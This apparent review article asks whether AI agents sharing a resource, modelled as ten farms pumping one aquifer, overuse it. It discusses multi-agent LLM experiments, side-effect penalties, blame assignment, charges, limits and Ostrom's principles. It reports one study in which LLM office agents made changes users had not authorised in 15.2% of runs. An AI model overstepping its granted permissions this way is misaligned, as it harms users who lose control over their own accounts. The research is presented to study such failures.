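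The programs then played one another. Willis and colleagues scored each group's total harvest from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. Groups made up entirely of collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size. Gemini's four-member groups did well even when every member was selfish, but a fully collective Gemini group of 64 scored only 50%. When most of a group's strategies were selfish, Claude's and GPT's results also got worse as the groups grew.

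Part of the reason is that one agent's overuse is harder to notice in a large group. By the formula above, a single agent that takes twice its share from a full resource leaves 84% of the stock for the next round in a group of four, and 99% in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when people choose their agents by results. Each of 512 users started with one of the models and one of the instructions, and tended to switch to the model and instruction of another user whose agent earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with the collective instruction, and the average score was 91%. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and the average score fell to 15%. Some small groups happened to contain only collective agents, which did so well that other users copied them. Almost every large group contained some selfish agents, which earned more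 than the collective agents in the same group.

Real users also choose agents for reasons other than earnings, and the exact figures depend on how strongly the simulated users react to earnings. But the ten farms illustrate the mechanism. If one breaks an agreement to pump 4 units each, it earns more than its neighbours, so farmers who copy the most profitable farm would copy the one that broke the agreement.

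### An energy reserve that runs dry

A group can take too much even when its members are told that heavy use will hurt them later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model manage four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and can cover 7.25 kWh from its own daytime surplus, which leaves 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total, to come from the reserve. The agents can also switch off some demand or contribute part of their surplus.

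The reserve regrows like a fish population, gaining rS(1 − S/K) each day, where S is the amount it holds, K is the most it can hold and r is the regrowth rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only r, so that the largest possible daily gain was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

Each agent was prompted to keep its own electricity running throughout the run. The agents were also told that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity for everyone, but they weren't asked to protect the reserve or to cooperate. They could see the reserve's level and expected regrowth, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The agents didn't know that each run would last 24 rounds.

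Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured over-use by the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half full, as a fraction of the half-full level, averaged over the run. They compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their combined service, which is much like the joint optimum of the ten farms. In the second, which they call open access, each household maximises only its own service over time, like a profit maximiser. Both benchmarks discount later rounds by a factor γ.

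| | Gain up to 13.75 | Gain up to 11 | Gain up to 10 | Gain up to 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The agents preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover their demand and overdrew it in both conditions where it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. To prevent this, each household needed to give up less than 0.5 kWh of the 10 kWh it wanted each night, because demand exceeded the largest daily gain by only 1.83 kWh. Instead, the households overdrew the reserve and later had to take energy from the public grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

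In the open-access comparison, even households that care only about themselves keep the reserve healthy at γ = 0.95, because they will need it later, so selfishness alone would not explain the depletion. The agents behaved more like selfish households with a γ between 0.90 and 0.92, which give later service less weight.

This conclusion depends on the choice of discount factor, γ. Open access stops depleting the reserve only at a γ of about 0.94. Nobody gave the agents a discount factor, though an instruction to keep the power on for as long as the run lasts suggests a high one. The benchmarks also assume infinitely many rounds and policies that never change from round to round, so they are only approximate for a run of 24 rounds.

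### Capacity left unused

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the opposite error. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to finish one computing job, and each could send it to server A or server B, or wait. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

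In a controlled version of this situation, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 decisions and never tried server A, which had recovered, even though half of the prompts included a reminder of when the report's information was from. Explaining that server A might recover and would then stay up helped much more. With that explanation and a more detailed report, 99% of the Haiku agents and 58% of the Luna agents tried it.

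The agents also crowded onto one server when the researchers showed them that server A was working. Nine jobs and one round were left. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, so the group could have completed eight. But all nine agents had the same information and couldn't see one another's choices. Nearly all the agents running on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, so about six jobs got done and B stood idle. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite crowded onto B instead and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

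If all nine agents independently choose A with the same probability, they can expect at most 7.40 jobs, when that probability is about 74%. No model reached 7.40 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku agents how many others were competing didn't fix the problem.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

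| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol and Gemini agents used the numbers to spread out without being asked. Across all groups, they chose A about equally often whether the numbers within a group were the same or different. Different numbers helped because agents in the same group could use them to make different choices.

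Server capacity left idle in one round is wasted, while water left in an aquifer mostly stays available. A closer parallel on farmland would be ten agents that can use either a canal or their own wells, and that all switch to the canal on the day it fills. But agents can also underuse a resource that carries over. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-turbo agents tended to argue for catches below what the lake could sustain.

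### Do newer models do better?

In GovSim's original results, the larger and more capable models sustained the shared resource for longer. The evidence is mixed on whether the models of 2026 have solved the problem.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and a standard prompt that asks the agent to reason before it acts. The resource lasted just over three of the 12 months on average (26.5%). GPT-4o had averaged 9.3 months two years earlier. The comparison favors GPT-4o, because its agents could talk to each other and Qwen's couldn't, and because the Qwen model is fairly small. Still, the Qwen result shows that a recent model can fail this test badly.

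More reasoning doesn't reliably help. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues let the models reason more in the scarcest condition, Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's gaps didn't improve. Sol and Opus also reasoned before they crowded onto server A. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models built for reasoning contributed less to a common fund than other models and avoided paying to punish those who contributed nothing.

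### Bad foresight, selfish aims or poor coordination?

Agents may exhaust a shared resource because they don't foresee the effects of their harvesting, or because they foresee them but care only about their own gain. They may also all want the resource to last but fail to agree on how much each one takes. These causes call for different remedies, since better forecasts won't help an agent that doesn't care about its neighbours, and a reward that also counts its neighbours' gains won't help if the agent can't work out how much it can safely take.

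The best evidence for poor foresight is from GovSim. Piatti and colleagues asked each model, outside the game, how much it would harvest in a given situation. Even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in this score accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived, although a generally more capable model would probably do better at both. When the researchers added a sentence to the agents' memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups lasted four months longer on average.

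They present this as a way to make agents ask, "What if everybody does that?" But with that sentence, the agents also didn't have to do the arithmetic, and they all had the same number to aim for. The improvement could therefore have come from better foresight or from easier coordination.

Willis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the effect of selfish aims, because they changed the instruction but kept the game and the models the same. Piatti and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind in GovSim. They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch became much less equal. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

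Coordination is harder to isolate. Suppose each of the ten farms' agents aims for total pumping of exactly 40 units and has to guess what the other nine will pump. If each expects the others to pump 3.5 units apiece, it pumps 8.5 itself, and the total is 85. If each expects 4.4, it pumps only 0.4, and the total is 4. A small error that all the agents share can therefore make them overshoot the target or leave most of the recharge unused, even though they all aim for the same total.

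The random-number experiment of Ezaki and colleagues shows such a failure most cleanly, because the prompts were the same in both conditions and only their grouping differed. But each agent was trying to finish its own job, and no stock was at risk. The study by Willis and colleagues comes closer to showing agents that want the best for the group but can't coordinate to achieve it. In one of their other games, a group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Groups with only collective strategies contributed too much, and the best results came from groups in which about half the strategies were collective.

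The strongest evidence on shared stocks comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose agents were labelled A0 to A4 and could not talk to each other. They prompted each agent to work out from the situation whether the group had to divide the resource, and then to take the share that went with its label. With this prompt, the resource lasted for 85.2% of the rounds, compared with 26.5% without it. Asking agents to predict what the others would do raised the figure only to 32.2%, perhaps because an agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to fish first.

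This prompt may have made the agents less selfish as well as better coordinated, because it described them as a team and included a reminder that what one takes is gone for the rest. The agents also needed some foresight for it to work. When the researchers removed the part about recognising a contested resource, survival dropped to 58.1%, because the agents divided up the whole stock instead of just the amount that would grow back.

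Talking also helps agents avoid over-use. In GovSim, four of the better models over-used the resource about 22% more when their agents couldn't communicate. But according to *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a version of GovSim wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) kept GovSim's rules and added a few lines to the prompt about how the agents regard one another. Groups of three whose members liked, trusted or listened to each other did clearly better than groups with the opposite relationships in 10 of 12 comparisons. The friendly version helped some models and hurt others compared with a prompt that left relationships out. Goodwill could make agents less selfish as well as easier to coordinate,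 and this result doesn't separate those two effects.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the draining of the energy reserve a coordination failure, but they acknowledge that limited planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows could have produced the same pattern. Their agents were also instructed to act selfishly and had no way to coordinate, so all three causes may have contributed.

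### From a fishing game to an aquifer

Agents in these games get much better information than someone managing a well does. In GovSim they know the size of the stock and the rule by which it grows, and they see every catch. In the energy game they see the reserve's level and its expected gain. Someone managing a well has to rely on a water level that also depends on the neighbours' pumping, and on an uncertain estimate of recharge. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people which suggest that uncertainty about the resource and differences between users increase over-use. They deliberately left both out of their own game.

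The games also show the effects of overuse much sooner than an aquifer would. If five GovSim agents exceeded the sustainable catch by 43%, the same margin by which the ten profit maximisers exceed recharge, the lake would hold 57 tons the next month instead of 100, an obvious drop. If the ten farms' aquifer held 800 units, it would lose about 2% in a year, and a wet season or a faulty gauge could hide that loss.

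*Emergent Spatial Traps in the Coevolutionary Commons* (Malčić, Roy and Waronig, 2026) simulates a case where water is plentiful enough to delay the consequences of over-use. Fifty households and 50 units of data-centre demand drew on scattered water sources and followed simple rules, with no language model involved. Cooperation was highest where water was scarce, because over-use did visible damage almost immediately, and it weakened with larger supplies. This result is partly built in, since the model's payoffs favour taking more when water is abundant. But the same reasoning suggests that a large, slow-changing aquifer gives agents little reason to hold back until much of the water is gone.

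Old measurements could cause similar trouble. The agents of Ezaki and colleagues avoided a working server because an outdated report listed it as down. An irrigation agent that relies on last winter's water table reading might make the opposite mistake and keep pumping after the level has fallen. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test this kind of mistake. But if agents treat both kinds of report alike, explaining how an aquifer responds to pumping would probably help more than telling them the reading is old.

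In other ways an aquifer tolerates overuse better than a fishery. When fish stocks fall, fewer fish are born, so the sustainable catch falls as well. In GovSim a lake with 60 tons of fish can support a catch of only 30. An aquifer's recharge doesn't shrink as the water table falls. The ten farms could over-pump for several years, return to 40 units and keep the water table steady at its lower level, though the lost water wouldn't come back while they kept pumping 40. If somebody is measuring the water table, a slow decline also gives people time to notice and change the agents' instructions.

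The story used to describe the resource also affects the result. GovSim's fishery, pasture and river follow the same equations, but with the standard prompt, Yuan and colleagues' agents survived for 46.5% of the rounds as fishermen, 21.3% as shepherds and 11.7% as factory owners. Piatti and colleagues also found that models did best with the fish, perhaps because the other two stories involve a second quantity, such as sheep as well as grass. Since changing fish to sheep can halve survival, none of these percentages is a forecast for groundwater. The games are better evidence about what makes over-use more likely, such as selfish instructions, larger groups and agents that can't talk to one another.

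## Can a penalty for side effects protect the resource?

The appeal of an impact penalty, the first of the three remedies, is that the designer doesn't have to list everything worth protecting.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world is from a baseline, which is an imagined course of events. The weight β sets how much that distance matters. Researchers developed the main versions of this penalty between 2018 and 2020 for simulated robots that might break a vase or push a box into a corner. The penalty is harder to apply to an aquifer because many farms cause the damage together.

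### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that a harmful change usually affects many goals at once. A factory robot that spills paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. They therefore give the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them:

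penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. The weight λ corresponds to β. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

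Suppose one of the ten farms' agents is deciding how much to pump this season. The aquifer holds 800 units, recharge adds 40, and the nine neighbours pump 5.71 each. The agent's one auxiliary goal is to have as much water as possible in the aquifer at the end of the season. If it does nothing, 788.6 units will be left. If it pumps 5.71, 782.9 will be left. The penalty is the difference, 5.7, divided by 788.6, or about 0.007. With λ at 1, that is subtracted from a payoff of almost 20, so λ would have to be in the thousands to make any difference.

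The penalty disappears if the auxiliary goal is instead the largest possible crop next season, because the agent can reach 72 whether or not it pumps now. This stays true until the aquifer is nearly empty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A farm that can still reach water has lost few options, even if its neighbours have to deepen their wells.

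### Relative reachability and future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, asks which states of the world the agent has put out of reach. It is the average, over all possible states s, of

max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

where x is the actual state and b is the baseline state. R(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent could get from x to s quickly, and 0 if it never could. Unlike a plain test of whether an action is reversible, this tells a small loss from a large one, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

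For the pumping decision, each of the 800 possible water levels is a state. The farm can still reach lower levels by pumping, but it can't return to higher ones, because the neighbours alone pump more than recharge and the level can't rise even if this farm stops. Pumping 5.71 units therefore puts about 6 of the 800 levels out of reach, which is again about 0.7%. If the neighbours pumped only 36 units between them, the aquifer would recover whenever the farm paused, and the penalty would cover only the delay. So this measure distinguishes water that comes back from water that doesn't, which neither yield nor profit can do.

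In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent gets a bonus for leaving the world in a condition where it could do other jobs later. The bonus is

β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ is higher the sooner the agent could finish it. D spreads the bonus over time. In this simple form, the agent has a reason to stop other people from using things up, since that also rules out later tasks. The full method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline, and sets

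Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′)

where n and n′ are the numbers of steps that the real and the imaginary agent would need, and γ is the discount factor. The agent then gains nothing by keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway. In a predictable world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

On the farm, a later task might be to start next season with a given amount of water in the aquifer. If the agent pumps, it loses the bonus for tasks that need 783 to 788 units. It loses nothing for a task that needs 795, because the neighbours' pumping has already made that task impossible.

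### How well did these penalties work in tests?

The first tests used gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. Krakovna and colleagues found in 2020 that the future-task agent without a baseline took the sushi off the belt, while the agent with a baseline left it alone. Both agents avoided the side effects in the other rooms, such as pushing a box into a corner. In the largest room, which required an approximate calculation, side effects fell from 3 per run to about 1. Turner and colleagues' agents needed only five random auxiliary goals to avoid a side effect in one of their gridworlds.

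*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. A small disturbance can therefore spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and the test also measures damage to green patterns, which the reward ignores. Agents trained on the reward alone did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

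In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent with the attainable utility preservation penalty, using a single auxiliary goal that a program had generated from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
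|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

These results are respectable for a penalty that includes no information about green patterns. But when the researchers raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving. Each agent was also alone in its world, so the experiments didn't require working out which agent had broken a pattern.

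Newer methods still depend on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a harm rate measured against a reference action, which the designer must supply or derive from an existing policy. For LLM agents, *RLVP* (2026) warns against training with a penalty alone, because the agent then learns to do nothing useful.

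Side effects remain common in LLM agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Checking actions against a list of permissions requires no baseline, but it would do little to protect an aquifer. Each farm's owner has authorised the pumping, so the test would record no side effects while the water table fell.

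### How much of the overdraft is one farm's doing?

The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, would be dangerous on a farm. The agent would be penalised for every fall in the water table, including falls the neighbours caused, so it would gain by switching off their pumps if it could. The same incentive arises in the sushi problem, where less is at stake.

To prevent such interference, designers usually compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had carried on. Krakovna and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that bad outcomes that would have happened anyway don't count as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. This is reasonable for a vase that the wind would have knocked over, but in the ten-farm example it excludes the depletion caused by the other nine farms, which is most of the problem.

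If one of the ten profit-maximising farms stops pumping, water gets cheaper to lift and the other nine pump 6 units each instead of 5.71. Total pumping falls from 57.1 to 54.0 units, so only 3.1 of the 5.7 units that the farm gave up stay in the ground. The overdraft is 17.1 units with this farm and would be 14 without it. Every farm has the same measured impact, so the ten impacts add up to 31.4 units, which leaves 45% of the 57.1 units pumped unattributed to any farm.

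A designer could make up for this by raising the weight. If the neighbours respond in this way, each unit a farm pumps leaves the aquifer 0.55 units lower, so a weight almost twice as large would restore the incentive. But the designer would need to know how the neighbours respond, and these methods don't provide that information.

Past depletion raises a separate problem. Attainable utility preservation normally uses a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing from the present moment on. After ten years of pumping 57.1 units, the aquifer is down from 800 units to 629. The stepwise baseline starts from 629, so the penalty covers only the effect of this season's pumping. If the baseline instead assumes the farm never pumped, the aquifer would now hold 660 units, and the agent is penalized for the missing 31 for as long as they stay missing.

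Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise version because an agent that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from the rubbish, and then keeps being penalized for having changed the course of events, may throw the vase away again. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in the 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Under a stepwise baseline, once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Pumping from an aquifer is more like opening the door than rescuing the vase, because we want the agent to undo its past pumping by letting the water table recover.

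Neither version fixes the more basic problem that the neighbours' overdraft is part of the baseline. If the baseline instead had every farm pumping 4 units, each agent's impact would be whatever it pumps beyond 4, which is a sensible measure. But choosing that baseline requires someone to decide how much water each farm may take, and once that is decided, a general theory of side effects adds little.

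The usual ways of choosing the weight don't help either, because they are based only on the agent's task. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does its job. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still allowed full task reward, or 90% of it for the approximate version. A yield maximiser that must reach 90% of its maximum crop pumps 8.2 units, and ten of them pump 82, twice the recharge. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that there may be no stable weight between one that stops the agent from doing anything and one that permits harm.

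### Dividing the blame among several agents

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses harm that arises only when several agents act together. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf can pass through a narrow corridor, but several at once block it for human workers. An aquifer can be harmed in the same way. A profit maximiser with the aquifer to itself would pump 10 units, far below the recharge of 40.

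In their method, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the harm that the plans do together, a second program divides that harm among the robots, and the robots plan again with their shares as penalties. Leaving out a tiny constant, the division works like this:

b = ½ × (H_max + H − Hᵢ)

blame = H × b / (sum of b over all agents)

H is the joint harm, H_max is the worst possible harm, and Hᵢ is the least harm that agent i could have brought about by changing only its own part.

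In one test, two real robots carried samples across a floor whose layout made some harm unavoidable. They spent 40.3% of their time in harmful states without the method and 10.3% with a version that also learned to estimate blame in new situations. Simulations with larger groups of robots also showed clear reductions.

Applied to the farms, the formula barely rewards restraint. Let the harm be the overdraft, with a maximum of 80 units, the figure for ten yield maximisers. If one farm has stopped and the other nine pump 6 units each, the overdraft is 14. The formula assigns 1.41 units of it to each farm that pumps and 1.31 to the farm that doesn't. H_max is there to keep the blame from going negative, but here it swamps everything else. A simpler rule, which charges each agent the difference it makes on its own, would assign 6 units to each pumping farm and none to the one that stopped. (A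 version of that rule hardly helped the two robots.)

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also rank the task above the side effects. Their robot picks the least harmful plan that keeps the loss in task performance within a set limit, called slack. Many routes through a warehouse are equally fast, so the robot can reduce side effects even with zero slack. A profit maximiser, however, has a single best quantity, 5.71, so with zero slack the penalty would change nothing. If all ten agents could give up 10% of their best available profit to pump less, they would settle at about 45 units in total. Reaching 40 takes a slack of about 18%, because when the other farms pump 4 units each, pumping 7 earns 29.4 and pumping 4 earns 24.

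Blame assignment needs a monitor with data on every farm's pumping and agents that accept the penalties it sends them. Meters can show how much each farm took, but dividing joint harm among the farms also requires a rule, and the choice of rule affects the result. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents that Matter* that different ways of testing an agent's contribution, such as removing it or asking a language model to judge it, measure different things. In *AUDITA* (2026), 138 of 145 failures in teams of AI agents had joint causes, and language models that judged who was responsible made much larger errors than a method based on trying every combination of agents.

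### A charge for each unit pumped

A designer who knows that water is the thing to protect can skip the general measures and subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each unit pumped. If the charge is t, ten profit maximisers stop where

12 − t = 2.1w

A charge of 3.6 gives w = 4, the joint optimum, because it equals the externality. When every farm pumps 4 units, one more unit raises the lifting cost by 0.1 for each of the 36 units that the neighbours pump. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes of this kind in 1920. Unlike a tax, a charge in an agent's reward involves no payment. The agent plans as if water cost more, and the farm keeps its full 24.

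| Agents | Charge per unit | Pumped per farm | Total pumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisers | None | 5.71 | 57.1 |
| Profit maximisers | 3.6 | 4 | 40 |
| Yield maximisers | 3.6 | 8.4 | 84 |
| Yield maximisers | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Profit maximisers, after recharge falls to 30 | 5.7 | 3 | 30 |
| Profit maximisers, only one farm charged | 3.6 | 2.6 (the others 5.9) | 55.4 |

The right charge depends on what else the reward contains. Yield maximisers need a charge of 8, as before, because their reward leaves out pumping costs. A district that set the charge at 3.6 because it believed all the agents counted these costs could end up with an overdraft of 44 units a year.

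The right charge also depends on the goal. If recharge falls to 30 units, a charge of 3.6 still maximises the farms' joint profit for the season, but they pump 10 units more than the aquifer regains. Keeping pumping equal to the new recharge requires a charge of 5.7.

If only one farm's agent has the charge, its owner loses 6.2 in profit and the nine neighbours gain 9.7 between them. The total falls by less than 2 units. The charge is a cleaner measure than the general impact penalties, but a single owner has no better reason to adopt it.

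The district can find the right charge without knowing the crop formula by adjusting it each year. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does something similar with a successor to attainable utility preservation, raising the penalty's weight after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. Suppose the district starts with no charge and each year adds 0.1 for every unit of overdraft. Ten profit maximisers would overdraw by 17.1 units in the first year, 9.0 in the second, 4.7 in the third and less than 1 in the sixth. With ten yield maximisers, the first year's overdraft of 80 units would raise the charge to 8, and there would be no overdraft in the second year. A real district would have noisier data, and a run of wet years could push the charge too low just before a drought.

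### A charge or a limit?

The district could instead limit each farm to 4 units. With full information, the charge and the limit lead to the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes which is better when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the resource is worth to its users.

Suppose a farm that pumps w units of water grows a crop worth 15w − w²/2 in a dry year and 9w − w²/2 in a wet one. Dry and wet years are equally likely, and the district has to decide before it knows which is coming. The ten farms' total profit is highest if each pumps 5 units in a dry year and 3 in a wet one.

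| | Dry year, per farm | Wet year, per farm | Profit lost, all ten farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Charge of 3.6 | 5.43 | 2.57 | 2.8 a year |
| Limit of 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 a year |

The charge does better here because it lets farms pump more when water is worth more to them. They overdo it slightly. Weitzman's general result, for straight-line relationships like these, is that the charge's advantage over the limit is

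σ² × (a − h) / 2a²

σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the water's value, which is 9 in this example. The slope a is how fast a farm's own gain from another unit falls as all the farms pump more, and h is how fast the harm to others rises. In this example a is 2.1 and h is 0.9, so the advantage is 1.22 per farm, or 12.2 for all ten. If harm rises more steeply than the farms' gain falls, the sign flips and the limit is better.

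Whether a charge or a limit works better depends on the aquifer's condition. With 800 units in stock, pumping 14 units too many in a dry year and saving 14 in a wet one does little lasting damage, which favours a charge. But if a spring that supplies a town dries up whenever pumping exceeds 40 units, savings in the next wet year come too late. In the example, the limit is better once each unit pumped above 40 does more than about 1.7 of damage to people outside the ten farms.

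Using AI agents is a further reason to prefer a limit over a charge. Weitzman's farms differ from the district's expectations by chance, so those errors average out, but a mistake about what the agents are maximising does not. Ten yield maximisers pump 84 units every year under a charge of 3.6. Under a limit of 4 each, they pump 40, the same as profit maximisers would.

### Building the limit into the agent

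A designer can put such a limit directly into the agent's planning. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the agent maximises its reward over only those plans that satisfy a constraint:

maximise the reward, subject to w ≤ 4

Researchers call the sequential version a constrained Markov decision process, which is closely related mathematically to a charge. Each binding constraint has a shadow price, the reward the agent would gain per unit if the limit were slightly looser. At 4 units, with the other farms also at 4, the shadow price is 3.6 for a profit maximiser and 8 for a yield maximiser. These are the same as the two earlier charges, but nobody has to calculate them because the optimisation produces them.

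Side-effect researchers had reasons for avoiding constraints. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that constraints work well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule. For example, an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. Turner and colleagues likewise didn't want to assume that a designer could specify every relevant constraint. Both objections are strong for a household robot, but with a pump, the designer knows what to limit and can measure it with a meter.

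A constraint fails if it limits the wrong quantity. Xu and He's budget for a single field, for example, would fail if a farm added more fields. The limit has to cover everything the farm draws from the aquifer, including water it buys from a neighbour's well, and someone has to lower it to 3 units per farm if recharge falls to 30. A limit also does little if only one farm adopts it. The other nine farms, still maximising profit, would respond by pumping 5.8 units each, and the total would fall only from 57.1 to 56.2. The owner could also remove the limit by changing the software, unless somebody outside the farm checks the meter.

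## Which rules have kept shared groundwater in use?

For decades, irrigators and governments have enforced limits on how much groundwater individual farms pump, and some of these limits have held much better than others.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom set out eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and Agrawal and colleagues list them all. Most of them have a working example in western Kansas. Since 2012, irrigators there have been able to propose limits on their own pumping through their local groundwater management district, and the state's chief engineer can make those limits binding. Kansas calls an area with such limits a local enhanced management area (LEMA). Several of these examples come from the Wichita County LEMA, which Durham, Barfield and Adrian (2026) describe in *Wichita County LEMA Written Testimony*.

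| Principle | What it does | Groundwater example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Settles who may use the resource and where it ends, so outsiders can't take what members save | The Wichita County limits cover one county, where irrigators need a water right to pump |
| Rules that fit the resource | Ties what people take to what the resource can bear | The Kansas Geological Survey estimates, area by area, how much pumping would hold water levels steady |
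| A say for users in making the rules | Brings in local knowledge and makes people readier to comply | Irrigators in Sheridan County voted to restrict themselves |
| Accountable monitoring | Shows who is keeping to the rules, through monitors who answer to the users | The Wichita County district compares reported pumping with allocations |
| Graduated sanctions | Starts with a light penalty and increases it for repeated or serious breaches | A district sends a warning for the first overrun, a fine for the second, and then locks the pump (a hypothetical case) |
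| Ways to settle disputes | Keeps quarrels from wrecking the arrangement | An irrigator in Wichita County can appeal to the district's board |
| Recognition by higher authorities | Stops a government from overriding local rules | The chief engineer's order gives local limits the force of law |
| Nested institutions | Leaves local matters to small groups and wider ones to larger bodies | The county's limits belong to a district plan, which the state reviews |

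Monitoring and sanctions depend on each other. In the ten-farm example, a farm that breaks an agreement to pump 4 units gains 5.4. If inspectors catch half of the farms that do this, a fine of more than 10.8 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Without meters, inspectors would catch almost nobody, and no realistic fine would be large enough to deter cheating. Ostrom still favoured small penalties for first offences. People who break a rule have often made a mistake or faced an emergency, and a light fine reminds them of the rule and reassures their neighbours that somebody is watching.

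Boundaries matter because limiting what each farm pumps doesn't limit the total. If ten more farms could drill and each got the same allocation of 4 units, the twenty would pump 80 units, twice the recharge, while all obeying the rules.

### Where the principles came from, and how they have held up

Ostrom gathered examples of people who had shared a resource for generations, including mountain pastures in Switzerland, village commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules varied so much that she looked for broader features that the successful cases shared. She then compared these cases with others that were fragile or had failed. One failure was in San Bernardino County, California, where groundwater overdraft continued although pumpers in several basins around Los Angeles had negotiated limits through the courts.

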